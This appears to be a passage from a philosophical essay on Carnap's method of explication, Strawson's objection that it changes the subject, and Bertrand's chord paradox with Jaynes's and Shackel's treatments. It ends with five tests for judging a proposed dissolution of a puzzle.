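One of Carnap's examples is how physicists replaced warmth with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, so the concepts are similar. Thermometers provide an exact rule for applying the new concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases that nobody could state in terms of how things feel.

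Carnap did not require a new concept to closely resemble the one it replaced. The everyday concept of a fish once covered almost anything that swam in the sea, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a much narrower concept because they could say far more about the animals the new one covered. But Carnap did ask people to make clear beforehand, with examples, which use of the old word they meant to replace. For Sleeping Beauty, that would mean saying whether "the probability of heads" concerns experiments or wakings, and the two sides may not agree that anyone can do this without prejudging the answer.

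Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A formal version that matched the old concept perfectly would teach us nothing new, but one that teaches us something new must differ from the old concept, so a critic can always say it is about something else. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization. They think Carnap was right to put fruitfulness first but could not give up similarity altogether, because without it we would have no reason to call the new concept a version of the old one.

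Their evidence that exactness can be fruitful comes from simple statistical formulas. In a study that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, trained counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes and reading a file on them. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Formulas are more consistent than experts, who can be swayed by the last case they saw.

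These successes are a limited guide to philosophical cases. The formula and the counsellors answered the same question, and the students' later grades showed which predictions were right. No later event will show whether Beauty's credence should have been 1/2 or 1/3, so it is much harder to tell an improvement from a change of topic.

Philosophers now often call the deliberate revision of concepts "conceptual engineering". Dutilh Novaes and Reck see Carnap's method as conceptual engineering, similar in spirit to Sally Haslanger's work on improving concepts for social criticism. On this view, the main question about a new concept is whether it serves our purposes better than the old one, so we have to know what those purposes are.

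### Strawson's objection

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that giving exact rules for scientific concepts does not solve typical philosophical problems about everyday concepts, but only serves "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018) argues in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* that this objection is more careful than people usually assume. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe. If we talk about temperature instead, the argument fails, because a plate's temperature doesn't depend on how it feels to anyone.

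But anyone who was puzzled about warmth will still be puzzled. Strawson thought that solving such a problem meant finding the mistake in the original argument and explaining why it had not looked like a mistake, and switching to temperature does neither.

Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, who also defends explication, pointed out that the comparison fails because the bacteriologist's problem was not about the pocketknife. Strawson had in mind people who want to understand a concept they already have.

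Carnap's reply does show that a lot depends on a concept's purpose. According to De Benedetto (2023), the reply makes a concept's exactness relative to a task. When astronomers discovered Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, they had to decide whether it was a tenth planet, and they adopted a new definition that excluded both. They wanted a principled way to classify objects in the solar system, not an explanation of a puzzle in the everyday idea of a planet, so it would be odd to accuse them of changing the subject.

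Maher argues in defence that we can keep both concepts and reason from one to the other. Someone who proves something about the exact concept can try translating the proof into ordinary terms and see whether it still seems sound. Pinder accepts this but points out that it works only because the old concept is kept. He distinguishes introducing an exact concept alongside the old one from replacing the old one completely, and thinks Strawson's charge applies mainly to replacement.

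Even completely replacing a concept can be harmless if one can rebuild the puzzle with the new one. Pinder's example is the argument that you don't know you are sitting in a chair, because you might be having a vivid dream. Suppose a philosopher replaces "knowledge" with "belief produced by a reliable process". Your belief about the chair may well be reliable, so the argument no longer works, but the replacement doesn't explain why it was convincing. Suppose instead that she adopts a concept of knowledge whose standards vary with the conversation. Each step of the argument may then be true by the standards of some conversation, although the steps are not all true by the standards of any single one. With this concept, she can rebuild the puzzle and offer an explanation of it.

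### A chord drawn at random

In the late 1880s, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. How likely is a randomly chosen chord of the circle to be longer than the triangle's sides?

A chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle exactly when it passes within half a radius of the centre. The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to distinguish. One can apply it to chords in at least three ways, although it seems to settle the probability that a random chord is longer than the side.

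| What is equally likely | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every angle between the chord and the tangent at one of its ends | The angle is between 60° and 120°, out of 180° | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the centre, up to the radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Every position of the chord's midpoint, by area | The midpoint lies in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

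Bertrand concluded that none of the three answers is false, none is exact, and the question is ill-posed. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that turning the circle should make no difference, which is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes disagreed. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes 1973), he pictures somebody tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't specify the circle's size, its exact position or the direction from which someone views it. So if the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these.

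Let *R* be the radius and *r* the distance from the centre to the middle of the chord. Jaynes shows that if neither the direction of view nor the size of the circle matters, the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance *r* of the centre must be

(*r*/*R*)^*q*

for some positive number *q*. The chord is longer than the side of the triangle when *r* is less than *R*/2, so the answer is (1/2)^*q*. This is 1/2 if *q* is 1 and 1/4 if *q* is 2. The method based on angles drops out, because a shower of straws that fitted it on one circle would not fit it on a smaller circle inside.

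Shifting the circle then determines *q*. Suppose a second circle of the same size lies slightly to one side of the first. Observers of the two circles have the same information, so they should use the same *q*, and they should agree on how likely a straw is to land in any given place. Each assigns a straw a probability density proportional to *r*^(*q* − 1), with *r* measured from the centre of their own circle. A straw that crosses both circles may pass 1 centimetre from one centre and 2 centimetres from the other. If *q* were 2, the observer whose centre is farther from the straw would consider that landing place twice as likely as the other would. They agree for every straw only if *q* is 1, so the answer is 1/2.

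Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle five inches across. The lengths of the 128 chords matched Jaynes's predicted distribution very closely. He explained that someone who can't aim well enough to be sure of hitting the circle certainly can't produce different patterns on neighbouring circles.

Jaynes drew the general lesson that we should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. If two problems give us the same information, we should give them the same answer. He admitted that this doesn't always work. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If every share of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem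 leaves so much unspecified that any answer would depend on some of the missing details.

### Did Jaynes answer Bertrand's question?

Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), distinguishes two ways to rescue the principle of indifference. One is to split Bertrand's question into several, each with its own answer. The other, which Jaynes chose, is to show that Bertrand's question is a single well-posed question.

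Louis Marinoff had tried to split Bertrand's question into several. He described seven procedures for producing a chord, calculated the probability for each, and held that anyone who doesn't specify a procedure hasn't asked a definite question. Shackel replies that somebody who asks the way to the river is asking one question, even though there are many ways to get there. Bertrand similarly wanted to know the probability for random choice in general. Not knowing the procedure is just more ignorance, which the principle of indifference was supposed to handle. Bas van Fraassen had already observed that the principle adds nothing if somebody has to tell us which quantity is uniformly distributed.

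This is a strong reply to anyone defending the principle. It has less force against someone who only wants to know what people were disagreeing about, because that person can accept Marinoff's list and stop there.

Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a different question. Jaynes's argument about neighbouring circles depends on a single straw crossing both. Bertrand asked about a chord of a circle, and nothing in his question implies that choosing a chord in one circle also chooses a chord along the same line in the next. Jaynes said that picturing straws did not distort the problem, but Shackel thinks it turned a general problem into a special case.

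Drory (2015) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Requiring that direction, size and position not matter leads to different equations depending on how one imagines the chords being produced, and Drory derives each of Bertrand's three answers this way. This makes it hard to maintain that symmetry alone determines the answer to be 1/2.

Jaynes's experiment with broom straws doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows only that he was right about tossed straws. If he had instead chosen pairs of points on the circumference with a fair spinner, he would have obtained 1/3 just as reliably.

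Shackel argues that averaging over all procedures doesn't avoid the need to choose, because there are infinitely many of them and no single way of weighting them counts as the even one. Different weightings give different answers, so Bertrand's problem recurs in the choice of weighting, and then again at the level above that. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a reply by defenders of averaging, grants that his criticism is pertinent in several respects. They separate the problem of specifying what is random from the problem of what "at random" means once that is clear. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) adds that indifference can't create a notion of size, so somebody has to supply one, and the paradox will keep returning whenever people leave this step implicit. This concedes much of Shackel's point, since the wording of Bertrand's question doesn't supply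 a notion of size.

Another response is to accept the conflict and learn from it. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) interpret the puzzle as a proof that a property they call labelling invariance fails. Roughly, this means that redescribing the possibilities can change which probabilities count as uniform. Suppose a square's sides are some unknown length up to 1 metre. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that its sides are under half a metre is 1/2, but if all areas are equally likely, it is 1/4. On this reading, people who expected one answer made a false assumption. Recognising this improves our understanding of the puzzle, but doesn't show which description to use.

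### Five tests

These two disputes suggest five questions to ask of any proposed dissolution.

1. Does the formal version explain why each rival answer attracted people?
2. Can somebody ask the old question again inside it?
3. Which parameter now carries the disputed matter, and what fixes it?
4. Does the difficulty return when the agent or the case changes slightly?
5. Does the formal version answer the hard cases or exclude them, and does any exclusion have an independent justification?

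The second half of Strawson's demand was to explain the appeal of the rival answers. *Dissolving the Question* sets a similar standard, requiring an account of how a mind produces the confusion. The table of chords explains the appeal quite well by tracing each answer to a natural way of picturing the draw. People who favour a dissolution need such an account because otherwise the losing side can say that nobody took its reasons seriously. Their critics should want one because it is evidence that the formal version concerns the original puzzle. They may still disagree about what it proves, since an answer can be attractive because it is correct, and explaining why people believe something doesn't refute it. Groisman's box of balls, for example, traces 1/2 to putting a green ball in and 1/3 to drawing one out.

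Asking the old question again tests whether a dissolution has removed the question or only the words for it. Physicists can't use temperature to ask whether the plate that Jessica and Luke touched is really warm, but that doesn't make the question confused. If someone who understands every detail of the formal version can still ask what she originally wanted to know, its supporters have more to do. If she can't, they should be able to identify the assumption she would have to add to ask it. Both sides have reason to try this test, because the result could count against either. They are likely to disagree when the formal language can't express the question, which a supporter may regard as success and a critic as a sign that the language is too limited. In Newcomb's problem, people who know exactly how Neal's predictor sorts its subjects into groups can still ask whether to take one box or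 both.

A formal version has to make choices that the vague question left open, and the old disagreement may become a disagreement about one of those choices. In Jaynes's treatment, it becomes a disagreement about *q*, which is fixed by a requirement about position that depends on thinking of chords as straws. Identifying such a parameter helps supporters, who can then argue that a fact or a purpose determines it, and helps critics see what the dispute is now about. The new disagreement may also be easier to settle, so the change isn't a failure in itself. The two sides may differ over what counts as fixing a parameter, especially if only somebody's preference fixes it. When Armstrong prices Beauty's coupon, her choice between adding and averaging her gains takes over the role of her credence, and Dai asked where such preferences come from.

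Changing a case slightly shows whether a repair has fixed the cause of a problem or only one instance of it. Bertrand blamed his paradox on there being infinitely many chords. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) rebuilds the puzzle with finite sets of equally likely chords. A simple example shows how the puzzle could arise without infinity. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle have 66 chords between them, and 18 of these, or about 27 per cent, are longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. If one instead draws chords in six directions, on both sides of the centre at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of the radius, half of the 48 chords are longer. Each set gives a definite answer, but the answer still depends on which set one chooses.

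Franz Brentano's attempted solution fails in a similar way. Brentano believed that the right answer was 1/4 and that Bertrand's other two methods had miscounted. For the method based on distance, he multiplied the 1-to-1 odds of a longer chord by a third, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 1/4. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, applies the same correction to the method based on angles, where the odds are 1 to 2, and gets 1 to 6, a probability of 1/7. Brentano had used a smaller correction there, which gives 1/4, but he didn't explain where it came from. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that a proposed successor to the principle of indifference does no better with the chords and leads to a new paradox.

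Someone who thinks she has found the cause of a problem should expect her repair to still work after slight changes to the problem. If a critic can't make the problem return with such changes, he has less reason to doubt her, though they can still argue about which changes are slight and which are unfair. For example, the chicken rule protects an agent from the spurious proof about the $10, but Demski's agents follow versions of this rule and still refuse to cross the troll's bridge.

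Leaving out hard cases is sometimes proper. Dutilh Novaes and Reck describe how Aristotle's definition of a deductive argument left out induction, analogy and argument from examples, all of which Greek debaters regularly used. He excluded them because he was interested in conclusions that follow by necessity. An exclusion is suspicious when its only justification is that the excluded cases cause trouble. People should have been able to accept the reason for it before they knew which cases it would remove, and that reason should be applied consistently.

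Shackel's article excludes Bertrand's midpoint method for a reason that seems to fail this test. All diameters share one midpoint, so the method gives them a total probability of zero, which Shackel finds objectionable for such a substantial set of chords. But the probability of drawing a diameter is also zero under the other two methods. In a later book, *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2024), Shackel looks for better grounds, restricting the principle of indifference to certain cases and deriving the restriction from a more general principle about knowledge and evidence.

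Supporters of a dissolution can accept this demand because every exact theory has limits and a good one can explain them, while critics can accept it because they can still object to a convenient limit without insisting that a theory cover everything. The two sides may disagree about whether a practical purpose is enough to justify a limit. Kosoy's guarantee for learning agents, for instance, doesn't cover one version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.
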